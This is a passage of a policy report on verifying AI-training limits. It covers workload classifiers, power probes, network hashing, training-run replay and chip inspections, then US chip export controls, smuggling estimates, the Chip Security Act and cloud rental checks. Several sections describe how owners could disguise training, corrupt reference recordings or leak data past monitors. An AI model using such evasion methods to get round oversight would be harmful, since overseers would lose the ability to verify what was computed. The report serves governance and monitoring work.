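All of this assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined owner might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult. They estimate that about a million of the world's AI chips would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of sales and ownership records. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a country could train a large model in a data center under the sea, but one in a disused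 mine would be much easier to maintain.

### Recognising training from its traces

Cloud companies' billing and operating records already contain some information about what kind of work a cluster does. Ansari reports that classifiers using signs such as power consumption, network traffic and memory use recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, without reading customers' data. However, those customers were not trying to hide anything, and as of April 2026 Ansari knew of no systematic test against customers who were.

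Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) supplied one in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They took nine measurements a second from Nvidia GPUs, including power, temperature and memory use, and built a classifier that identified training 98.2% of the time. They then devised 20 families of disguise, such as alternating training with answering questions or imitating cryptocurrency mining, and tested the classifier on each family without training it on any examples from that family. Accuracy averaged about 92%, but fell to 43% against the hardest disguise.

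The classifier also mistook about 3% of other work for training, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs used only to answer questions might produce 3,000 false alarms at once. A customer can also split a training run among several cloud companies, so that none of them sees a large one.

These measurements pass through software on the machine. A cloud company can still use them to watch its tenants, but a state that owns the data centre could send invented readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cable of an H200 GPU and sampling the current 10 million times a second. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

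The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power at each step, when the GPU updates the weights. The best disguise made small updates to an add-on set of weights and hid them among ordinary answers. The classifier caught this between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time after Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to detect the dip. Their four disguises also slowed training by between 28% and 69%.

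Another approach is to record what the permitted work looks like and raise an alarm at anything else, so the verifier doesn't need to guess how the owner will cheat. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary answers, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 20,000 GPUs would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. Since a large training run needs many GPUs, a verifier could reduce the burden by looking for alarms that occur on many GPUs at once.

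The method's weak point is the reference recording used to set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson put about 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of disguised training altogether, and it raised no extra alarms that might have warned the verifier. An inspector would therefore have to supervise the recording closely. These experiments also used one GPU and a very small model, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would work on a rack of 72 GPUs.

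### Tapping the network

Training across many chips moves far more data than answering questions does. Scher and Thiergart suggest enforcing pod limits with equipment outside the chips. Each group of, say, 128 chips would have only a slow external connection, which could carry text but not ordinary training updates. Inspectors could install such a limit with minor changes to existing equipment and without seeing any code. Like limits built into chips, it would be less effective against training methods that exchange updates only occasionally.

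A verifier could also keep a record of everything that enters or leaves the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a device on each outside connection hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the owner stores the traffic. Later the verifier can pick any hash and require the owner to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work would have produced it.

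Rival states would struggle to agree on a chip to do the hashing, so the design does not require them to. Passive optical splitters give each side a copy of the light on the cable. The owner can confirm that only hashes go to the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that nobody has altered them.

The owner could still hide data in the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits a second this way in the worst case, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The device also can't detect secret work inside the cluster if the result is short enough to smuggle out. The researchers have simulated the device in software but haven't built the hardware. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

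### Inspectors and the chips themselves

Inspectors can enter a data centre today. Scher and Thiergart describe them counting the chips and setting up cameras to make sure that none leave. They argue that this access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. But inspectors might also be spies, and a visit reveals little about what the chips did the previous week.

The most revealing evidence is inside the chip. Attestation can show what software a chip loaded, if the chip's keys are secure. Belfield describes a less intrusive check that tells an auditor only whether a chip is in use. The auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips, and a late response may mean that a chip is busy with an undeclared training run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, goes further and proposes firmware that occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in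 the chip's memory for an inspector to retrieve later.

### Six layers, and what they have in common

Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification. Each layer, once fully developed, is supposed to be able to verify compliance alone. They treat satellite images as a supplement to these layers because they consider such evidence less robust.

| Layer | Source of evidence | How it could fail |
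|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Records made inside the chip | Someone steals the chip's key or builds in a back door |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The owner disguises the data or uses a link without a tap |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar measurements | The owner disguises the work or corrupts the reference |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who come forward | Only a few loyal people know |
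| Interviews | Staff who answer questions | Those people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted messages | The secret is well kept, or other states don't believe the findings |

Using several layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss 30% of violations, and their misses are independent, only 2.7% of violations get past all three. Combining one layer from each group comes close to this independence, because a stolen chip key doesn't affect a power sensor and disguising a power trace doesn't stop an engineer from talking.

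Other combinations of layers share more weaknesses. A small and loyal team defeats both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. The taps and sensors both probably need a trusted cluster to analyse their data, so a flaw in that cluster could compromise both. The three technical layers cover only the sites the verifier knows about. At a hidden site, the verifier has to rely on people, intelligence and satellites. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which is fair for declared data centres but too generous for undeclared ones.

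### Replaying a training run

To check declared work in detail, a verifier can repeat part of it. Jia and colleagues introduced this idea in 2021 under the name proof-of-learning, and Shavit adapted it for regulators. The developer keeps a training transcript, a record complete enough for someone else to repeat any stretch of the run:

1. Before training, the developer hands over hashes of the starting weights, the training program and the data.
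2. During training, it saves snapshots at regular intervals. Each contains the weights and everything else needed to continue from that point, including the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator.
3. It gives the verifier a hash of every snapshot, so that it cannot secretly alter one later.
4. The verifier chooses some segments of the run at random.
5. A machine that both sides trust loads the snapshot at the start of each chosen segment, repeats the training, and compares the result with the next snapshot.
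6. The verifier compares the transcript with snapshots that the chips' firmware saved. Weights that belong to no transcript are evidence of an undeclared run.

The developer has to hand over the hashes before the verifier chooses which segments to check. If the developer knew the choice in advance, it could compute those segments honestly and invent the rest. The last step matters because a perfect transcript of one training run doesn't rule out a second run on other chips.

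The trusted machine protects the developer's secrets because the verifier only needs to learn whether the results match. Cryptographers can in principle prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its contents, but according to Ansari, Shavit judged such proofs too inefficient for large training runs. The machine could be fairly small, since replaying 1% of a GPT-4-sized training run would occupy 200 H100s for a month. Both sides could examine and guard 200 chips far more thoroughly than 20,000. They would still have to agree on who makes the chips, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order".

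The rounding differences that can change a model's answers also affect replay. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and over thousands of training steps two honest runs can diverge. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) avoided this in *ReplayAudit* with software that always does the arithmetic in the same order. They reproduced 2,100 steps down to the last bit on models of 7 to 14 billion weights.

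Checking the strangest-looking steps first cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the cheat had changed the size of the training updates. When the cheat skipped updates instead, the records looked normal, and the method took 38% longer than choosing steps at random.

Exact replay is harder if the verifier's chips differ from the developer's. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how far gradients, the corrections that training makes to the weights, drift apart in honest runs on different GPUs, and rejects anything outside that range. Every attack tested failed, including one designed with knowledge of the rules, and under fixed settings the check wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest segments. It added 14.3% computing overhead. But the method doesn't keep the training data private in a dispute, and it relies on a committee with an honest majority, so it suits a company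 checking a contractor much better than two hostile governments checking each other.

A treaty that limits training but allows inference must check inference as well, or an owner could pass off any computation as inference. Rerunning a model's answers works well for this, and can also help expose theft of the model's weights. *DiFR* (2025) reports that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. An owner could hide data in the remaining mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues note that DeepSeek has published software that makes a leading model's arithmetic repeatable with supposedly little loss of speed, which could remove most of the room for hiding data.

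The training tests so far have involved adapting existing models. Ansari found no system ready to verify a frontier training run from the start. Replay also can't show whether honestly declared training was harmless. A developer could train a model on dangerous data, declare the data's hash truthfully, and pass every check. A person, or a program on the trusted machine, would also have to examine the data.

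### How many chips to check

The formula for finding tampered chips also works for traces of forbidden training. Suppose 1% of the chips on a register hold evidence of forbidden training, such as a snapshot that matches no transcript. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, the probability of finding at least one with evidence is:

P = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The number of chips inspectors need to examine hardly depends on the total, so 300 is enough for a country with 100,000 chips or two million. Inspectors who examined only 30 would have a 26% chance of success.

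This result assumes that the owner can neither predict which chips the inspectors will choose nor swap them before the visit. It also assumes that the firmware saved the evidence, that nobody has erased it, and that the inspectors will recognise it. If they recognise it only half the time, the 95% falls to 78%.

The 1% share is also an assumption. A run on 20,000 chips is 1% of a fleet of two million, but only about 0.13% of the world's 15 million or more H100-equivalents. Inspectors sampling from the world total would need to examine about 2,250 chips to have the same 95% chance of finding the run. A developer could lower the share further by training on fewer chips for longer. If the forbidden run took place on unregistered chips, inspectors would have no chance of finding it by examining registered ones.

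### The nuclear comparison

People who propose AI treaties often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Ansari finds real similarities. Uranium and AI chips both have peaceful and dangerous uses, require large investments, can be counted by inspectors, and come from supply chains with a few points where governments can intervene. The agency keeps accounts of declared nuclear material at each facility and checks them with visits, cameras, satellite images and environmental samples. For AI chips, a register could serve as the accounts, and power measurements could serve some of the same purpose as the samples.

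The comparison with nuclear material also fails in other ways. Nuclear material is radioactive, so border detectors can find it, but a crate of GPUs gives off nothing unusual. Inspectors can also learn a lot from the nuclear material itself, since reactor fuel normally needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb. An AI chip needs no such conversion. The same chip can answer customers' questions and then train a forbidden model, and it will look the same afterward. Counting uranium is therefore a large part of nuclear verification, but inspectors who have counted chips still have to determine what those chips are computing.

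Unlike a bomb, a model's weights can also be copied indefinitely, so inspectors who discover a forbidden training run after it has finished may be too late to contain the result. Finally, the nuclear system took decades to build and still has gaps.

The treaty on chemical weapons may be a closer match in one respect, because many of the chemicals it covers have ordinary industrial uses and its inspectors also have to work out what a legitimate-looking plant is doing. Its members can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and a similar power would be useful against undeclared data centres.

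### The tools that treaties need

Ansari surveyed 20 hardware-based mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on AI, and rated each for readiness and usefulness in four settings: domestic regulation, an agreement between two states, a treaty among many states, and self-regulation by companies. Domestic regulators are in the best position because they can use cloud records, workload classifiers and reporting rules, which already exist. Treaties are in the worst position because most of the tools they need are still only proposals, including training transcripts, on-chip meters, FlexHEG and off-switches.

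The mismatch is understandable. A domestic regulator can demand documents and punish a company that lies, so it can get by with fairly weak technical evidence. A treaty inspectorate has no police force and may be inspecting a government with its own chip laboratories.

Still, the survey's ratings are less bleak than its headline. Four of the tools that Ansari rates as a strong fit for treaties are usable now or close to it: physical inspections, power monitoring, chip registers and controls on chipmaking equipment. The obstacle to these four is more political than technical, because they require governments to admit foreigners or share records they would rather keep private. The tests of disguised training that followed the survey in 2026 have also improved classifiers and power probes, but not enough for a state to rely on them safely.

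One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would place inspectors permanently at declared data centres and have declared work rerun to check it. Where these methods can't provide enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. The owner would therefore lose computing time wherever monitoring fell short, which would give it a reason to help develop better tools.

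## Who may buy advanced AI chips, and is the rule enforced?

No treaty limits AI computing, but since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict who may buy the most advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls, which also cover chips made abroad with American technology. TSMC therefore has to follow them when it makes a chip in Taiwan, and so does a Singaporean company that resells the chip to a customer in Malaysia. The controls aim to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power that frontier AI requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest rule.

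### Which chips the rules cover

The rules sort chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

An H100 can perform up to 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 times 8, or 15,832. Multiplying by the bit length makes chips comparable even if one manufacturer advertises 8-bit speeds and another 16-bit speeds. Since October 2023, any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has been in the most restricted category.

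BIS issued three rules on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and October 2023, according to the US government's auditor, GAO. Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that fell just below each new threshold, as *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts. The 2022 rule covered only chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which was about as powerful as an H100 but had slower links. The 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test. Nvidia then offered the H20, which has a TPP of only 2,368 but fast memory, which suits it better to running finished models than to training new ones.

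### Four years of changing rules

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Close allies would have had easy access, while most other countries could have bought only a limited number. Industry and several allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but for the next eighteen months companies weren't sure which parts still applied.

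In 2025 the US government loosened its restrictions on chip sales to China. In August it approved sales of the H20 in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December President Trump approved sales of the far more powerful H200, whose total processing performance (TPP) is about the same as the H100's, in return for 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the H200s travel from Taiwan to China by way of the United States, where the government can charge a duty on arrival. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* points out that these payments give the government a financial stake in sales it is supposed to restrict.

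A House committee found that the US government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Some approved buyers were on the Pentagon's list of companies it alleges have Chinese military backing. The total computing power of the approved chips depends on their type. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), 900,000 H20s would equal about 135,000 H100s, while 900,000 H200s would equal 900,000 H100s. The buyers may not have received all the approved chips.

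A new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 formally cancelled most of the Diffusion Rule. It also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk of diversion (the movement of exported chips to a buyer or country not allowed to have them). No licence is needed if the final buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States, but the seller has to report the transaction. Microsoft could therefore install Nvidia GPUs in a Malaysian data centre without a licence, while a Malaysian company would need one.

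This approach is narrower than the Diffusion Rule, and smugglers can adapt by setting up shell companies in countries not on the list. They might also pose as American buyers. The reports on exempt sales should help BIS detect this, if it has the staff to read them.

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own chip designs manufactured abroad. A factory must presume that any advanced processor it makes is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule removes some ways to overcome this presumption when the designer is not on an approved list. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so some details may change. The next section covers the separate problems raised by the rule's limits on renting chips to Chinese companies.

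### How a sale is licensed

Suppose a Malaysian company wants to buy 1,000 H200s. The process is roughly as follows:

1. The seller works out the chip's category, mainly from its TPP.
2. It checks the destination, the buyer's headquarters and those of any parent company. It also checks whether the buyer is on a US government blacklist.
3. If the sale needs a licence, the seller applies to BIS, describing the buyer, any intermediaries and what the buyer plans to do with the chips.
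4. BIS consults other departments, including Defense and State. It can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions, such as a ban on resale.
5. The seller ships the chips. The buyer must follow US rules if it later sends them to another country or transfers them to someone else in Malaysia.

Before November 19, this sale would generally not have needed a licence. The seller had to look for warning signs, and no official examined the buyer beforehand. The main benefit of the new requirement is that BIS can now ask questions before the chips leave. But it has to do so for every such buyer in five more countries, and most of those buyers are probably honest.

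### Where resellers break the chain of knowledge

A chip can pass from Nvidia to a server maker, then to a distributor, a reseller and a data centre. Each company usually knows its own customer but has to rely on that customer's word about the next buyer. A smuggler needs to deceive only one of them, and the companies further up the chain may never find out.

It can be hard to tell from a seller's records where its chips go. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for $23.7 billion, 18% of its revenue, but goods it shipped there made up less than 2% of its revenue. So at least $21 billion worth of products went elsewhere. That amount would buy about 700,000 AI chips at $30,000 each.

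Nvidia explained that many customers use Singapore offices to handle invoices for products they need in other countries, so that figure is not an estimate of smuggling. But a smuggler's order could look the same as any other on an invoice. Nvidia now reports revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters, and acknowledges that the final customer and the delivery address may be different.

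A company also breaks the rules if it sells chips knowing that the buyer will divert them. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller can't escape liability by ignoring obvious warning signs. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, a written statement to the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia's chief executive wrote that he believed the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting or would divert them to China (Huang, 2026). His statement could be true even if many of Nvidia's chips ended up in China.

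The committee was particularly interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that news reports had linked to possible chip diversion. Huang wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating. In May 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At the hearing on December 3, 2026, he conceded that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

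He added that no company could stop smuggling by itself. Nvidia has created posts for a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. These changes may help Nvidia spot suspicious customers, but they are less useful against a reseller two steps down the supply chain, whose customers Nvidia may never deal with.

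### How many chips do smugglers move?

Epoch AI and CNAS estimate from modelling that smugglers brought more than 450,000 AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025 combined. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so any total depends heavily on assumptions. CNAS's earlier estimate for 2024 alone had a median of 140,000 but ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Together, the central estimates imply that smuggling more than doubled in 2025, although changes in method could explain part of the increase.

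One way to estimate the total is to start with known cases:

N = K / s

Here N is the total number of smuggled chips, K is the number in known cases, and s is the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have discovered. Nobody knows s, which according to Feldgoise might be half or far less.

A prosecution that began in March 2026 shows how much estimates of total smuggling depend on the share attributed to a single case. Smugglers allegedly sent $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips in Supermicro servers to China, using fake servers as cover, according to Wccftech. Assuming a price of $300,000 to $500,000 per eight-chip server, that sum would buy between 40,000 and 67,000 chips. If this case were half of all smuggling, the total would be between 80,000 and 134,000 chips. If it were a tenth, the total would be between 400,000 and 670,000, a range that includes the 450,000 estimate.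 These are allegations, and the court may find that fewer chips reached China.

Another approach is to compare the number of chips sold with the number that known buyers have installed, and treat part of the difference as smuggling. This can capture undiscovered smuggling, but it can also count chips in warehouses or in data centres whose size is secret. Nvidia says, for example, that most of the gap in the Singapore figures has an ordinary explanation.

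At the Senate hearing, senators pressed Huang on how chips had reached China and how many had. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) examines what Huang’s answers left unresolved. Chris McGuire worked on the National Security Council under President Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

The estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips over two years works out to about 19,000 a month, while the approvals that the House committee counted come to about 150,000 a month. Even if smuggling were several times larger than estimated, the US government would have authorised more chips for China than smugglers delivered. Smuggling may still matter out of proportion to its volume, because smugglers can supply chips that the US government will not license, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A B200, which is a Blackwell chip, has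 a TPP of 36,000, more than twice that of an H200.

### What BIS can do

BIS can refuse a licence, attach conditions to one, and send officers to check whether chips are where the buyer said they would be. It can also put a company on the Entity List, which bars American firms from selling controlled goods to that company without permission. US law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of an illegal sale, and prison terms of up to 20 years for deliberate violations.

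Fines deter only if smugglers expect to be caught often enough. Suppose a smuggler can sell chips in China for a markup *m*, as a share of their price, and has a probability *p* of having to pay the maximum fine. The expected profit on each dollar of chips is then:

m − 2p

With a 10% chance of being fined, a smuggler profits on average at any markup above 20%. To make a 50% markup unprofitable, the chance would have to exceed 25%. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people US authorities can arrest. A shell company in another country can close as soon as the chips have left, so the fine may never be paid.

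Nvidia, Supermicro and the large distributors are easier to hold responsible than smugglers, because they have assets and reputations to lose. BIS can reach far more of the trade by making these companies check their customers than by pursuing smugglers one by one. Congress has focused on Nvidia for the same reason, although Nvidia says it complied with the rules.

BIS has few inspectors, and the new licence requirements will add to its work. Senators are also questioning whether it has used its existing powers. At the hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the committee, asked why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, in case he doesn't appear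 voluntarily on December 17. More inspectors could reduce smuggling, but limiting sales that the government approves would require stricter rules.

### The Chip Security Act

The best-known proposal for better enforcement, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to keep checking where chips are after exporting them. A bipartisan group of eight House members introduced it on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, also proposed adding it to that year's defence bill. He begins his text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, by arguing that American technology should be the foundation of AI worldwide and that supplying allies with advanced computing would build goodwill. On this view, tracking would let the United States sell more chips abroad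 because it could be more confident about where they ended up.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. It would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and location pings. "Attestation" here means a statement by the company, not the cryptographic report that a chip signs about its software.

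These options provide very different levels of protection. A ping that reaches a nearby server quickly enough can show that a chip is not in China. A written statement offers little protection, because a smuggler's shell company would sign one too. Rehman explains that any one of the options would satisfy the bill, and that the Commerce Department would choose which. The Act could therefore lead to a serious tracking system or to little more than extra paperwork, depending on the department's choice, and many of the bill's supporters think the department has been too lenient.

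The March version would also require companies to tell BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted place, or when they find signs of tampering. This may be its most useful provision, because BIS often doesn't know that chips are missing. With a prompt report, it would know which buyer to question.

Rehman's main complaint is that the bill is too slow. The March version doubled most of the original deadlines:

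| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| Companies must report missing chips or tampering | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| The Commerce Department must assess stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| The department requires stronger mechanisms, if appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

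If the March version became law in December 2026, basic checks might not start until December 2027 and stronger ones until the end of 2030. At the estimated smuggling rate for 2024 and 2025, about 110,000 chips would reach China in the extra six months before the basic checks began, though the Act would have stopped only some of them.

The criticism is persuasive for the basic checks, because Nvidia already has software that reports where GPUs are. It is weaker for more robust mechanisms built into the chip, which engineers have to design, test and protect against tampering. A hurried standard could commit every exporter to a design that smugglers soon learn to defeat. The deadlines are also upper limits, so the Commerce Department could act sooner.

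Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections could let an owner move incriminating items off the site before the inspectors arrive. This problem is easier to fix, because the Commerce Department could require some visits at short notice without changing the law. Another weakness is that the department is allowed but not required to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Without one, inspectors would lack the central registry that IAPS recommended.

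### The industry's objections

Nvidia's objection to "kill switches" does not apply directly to the Act. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, argues in *The Chip Security Act* that the text "explicitly forbids" back doors, kill switches and spyware. But the sentence it cites provides only that nobody may interpret the Act as requiring these features, which is weaker than a ban. That sentence would stop the Commerce Department from using this law to demand a kill switch, but would not obviously stop a manufacturer from including one or Congress from requiring one later.

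The Semiconductor Industry Association raised a more practical objection in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The first two descriptions were fair for pings, which nobody had yet used to police exports on a large scale. The third is harder to defend, because the March version requires only techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect, and it accepts inspections, which governments and companies have carried out for decades.

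Representative Bill Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia also suggests that tracking is feasible. He recalled that when he discussed the technical details with the company's representatives, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia's decision in November 2026 to make its tracking tool compulsory for many foreign customers is further evidence that tracking is feasible, at least for customers who cooperate.

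Foster's account doesn't show whether tracking would catch smugglers. Even if a company can build a tracking system, a determined owner can still evade it, for example by unplugging the chips. The industry would have a stronger case if it argued that the costs would fall mainly on honest customers while smugglers evaded the checks. CSET's finding that pings are cheaper than inspections is only a partial answer to this argument, because it doesn't show that pings would catch smugglers.

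### The defence bill of December 2026

The Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach the Act to the bill, along with two other chip measures, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act. China's government objected that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

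The three measures advanced slowly until the controversy over Nvidia and Megaspeed. Reports that Huang had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence, gave them momentum, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. China denies the accusation, and Huang told the Senate that he never gave her confidential information. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, gave the measures their final required approval on the day Huang testified (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

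Congressional leaders published the negotiated bill on December 8. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report, confirms from other press coverage that it includes all three Acts. Their main provisions, as reporters describe them, are:

| Act | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months |
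| Chip Security Act | Require companies to track exported chips |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China |

McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act, but it would still stop China from buying several advanced tools it can currently get. He said the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. If the bill became law in December 2026, the Blackwell ban would last until at least mid-2028. The ban targets a more advanced generation of chips than the H200, which the government currently licenses for China case by case.

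Press accounts only outline the tracking requirements, and the negotiators may have changed the deadlines or mechanisms in the March version. The US House of Representatives' text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is more than 4,000 pages long and also covers military construction, water projects and forests. That breadth helps the chip measures, because a member of Congress who dislikes them would have to vote against the whole package to oppose them.

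The bill was not law as of December 9. The House had passed its own version in July, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), but both chambers still had to pass the negotiated text and send it to the president. The House Rules Committee was due to consider the text that day, and a House vote could follow within the week. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the sudden progress to criticism of Nvidia from both parties.

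Foster already plans to go further in the new year by proposing that advanced GPUs need a licence to operate, which a system would verify before each chip could connect. That would let the government restrict a chip after its sale, which the Chip Security Act's supporters have insisted the Act does not do. The proposal would also help Nvidia argue that a tracking requirement is the first step towards a kill switch.

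## Who may rent advanced AI chips?

A company that may not import an advanced AI chip can often rent one in another country. Engineers in Shanghai can log in to a data centre in Malaysia, upload their training data, run the job and download the finished weights. The chip stays in Malaysia, so a location check would find nothing wrong. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* gives the example of iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company that gained access to Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud providers and other intermediaries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls renting "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get round the limits on chip sales.

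BIS concluded in 2009 that US export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a guide by the law firm Wiley Rein. BIS changed its position in November 2026.

### What a cloud company can see and stop

A cloud company knows the name on the account, who pays the bill, and the network addresses the customer logs in from. It also knows how many chips the customer uses, for how long, and how much data they send. It usually can't see what they are computing, especially if they use confidential computing. Classifiers that infer the type of work from power use and similar signs are much less accurate when the customer tries to disguise it.

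A cloud company can refuse a customer, limit how many chips the customer rents, or close the customer's account. Closing an account takes minutes and ends access to every chip the customer was using, whereas nobody can recall a chip already sold to a buyer in China. Renting advanced chips to a customer who may not be trustworthy is therefore safer than selling them, provided that the cloud company knows who the customer is and is willing to act.

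Closing a customer's account does not undo finished training, because the customer may already have downloaded the model's weights. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that the Trump administration never enforced, would also have controlled exports of some advanced models' weights. BIS has now removed that control, so the government has to act before or during the rental.

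Several companies may also stand between the chips and the person using them. A landlord may lease a data hall to a neocloud, which leases servers to a reseller, which sells time on them by the hour. The landlord can switch off the power but may never learn who the final customer is.

### Checking who the customer is

Banks have to establish who their customers are before opening an account, a process called "know your customer" (KYC). A similar check for a cloud company would go roughly like this:

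1. Collect the customer's legal name, registration number, address and payment details, and compare them with official records.
2. Trace who owns and controls the customer, up to the last parent company.
3. Look for all of those names on US government blacklists.
4. Compare what the customer does with what it said it would do. A Singapore design studio that rents 5,000 GPUs and logs in only from Hangzhou deserves a phone call.
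5. Repeat the check when the owners change or the orders grow.

Tracing a customer's owners is the hardest part. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Cayman Islands company, which owns 60% of a Singapore start-up. The Chinese company's share of the start-up's profits is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, but it can outvote everyone else at both levels. A cloud company that checked only whether this indirect share was above 50% would miss that control. Some countries also keep owners' names secret, so the cloud company may have to trust documents the customer supplies.

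A customer can also divide a large order among ten providers under ten names. Each provider sees only a modest customer because it cannot look at its competitors' records. A government could notice the pattern if every provider had to report. The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, called for reports on foreigners' use of US cloud services, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). Those reports would not have covered foreign cloud companies.

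The US government also relies on identity checks inside China. Its January 2026 conditions for selling some advanced chips there, published in the Federal Register, require the buyer to use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A Chinese cloud company would thus have to turn away some Chinese customers to comply with US rules. The Institute for Security and Technology considers the conditions difficult to audit or enforce once the chips have arrived.

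### The rule of November 2026

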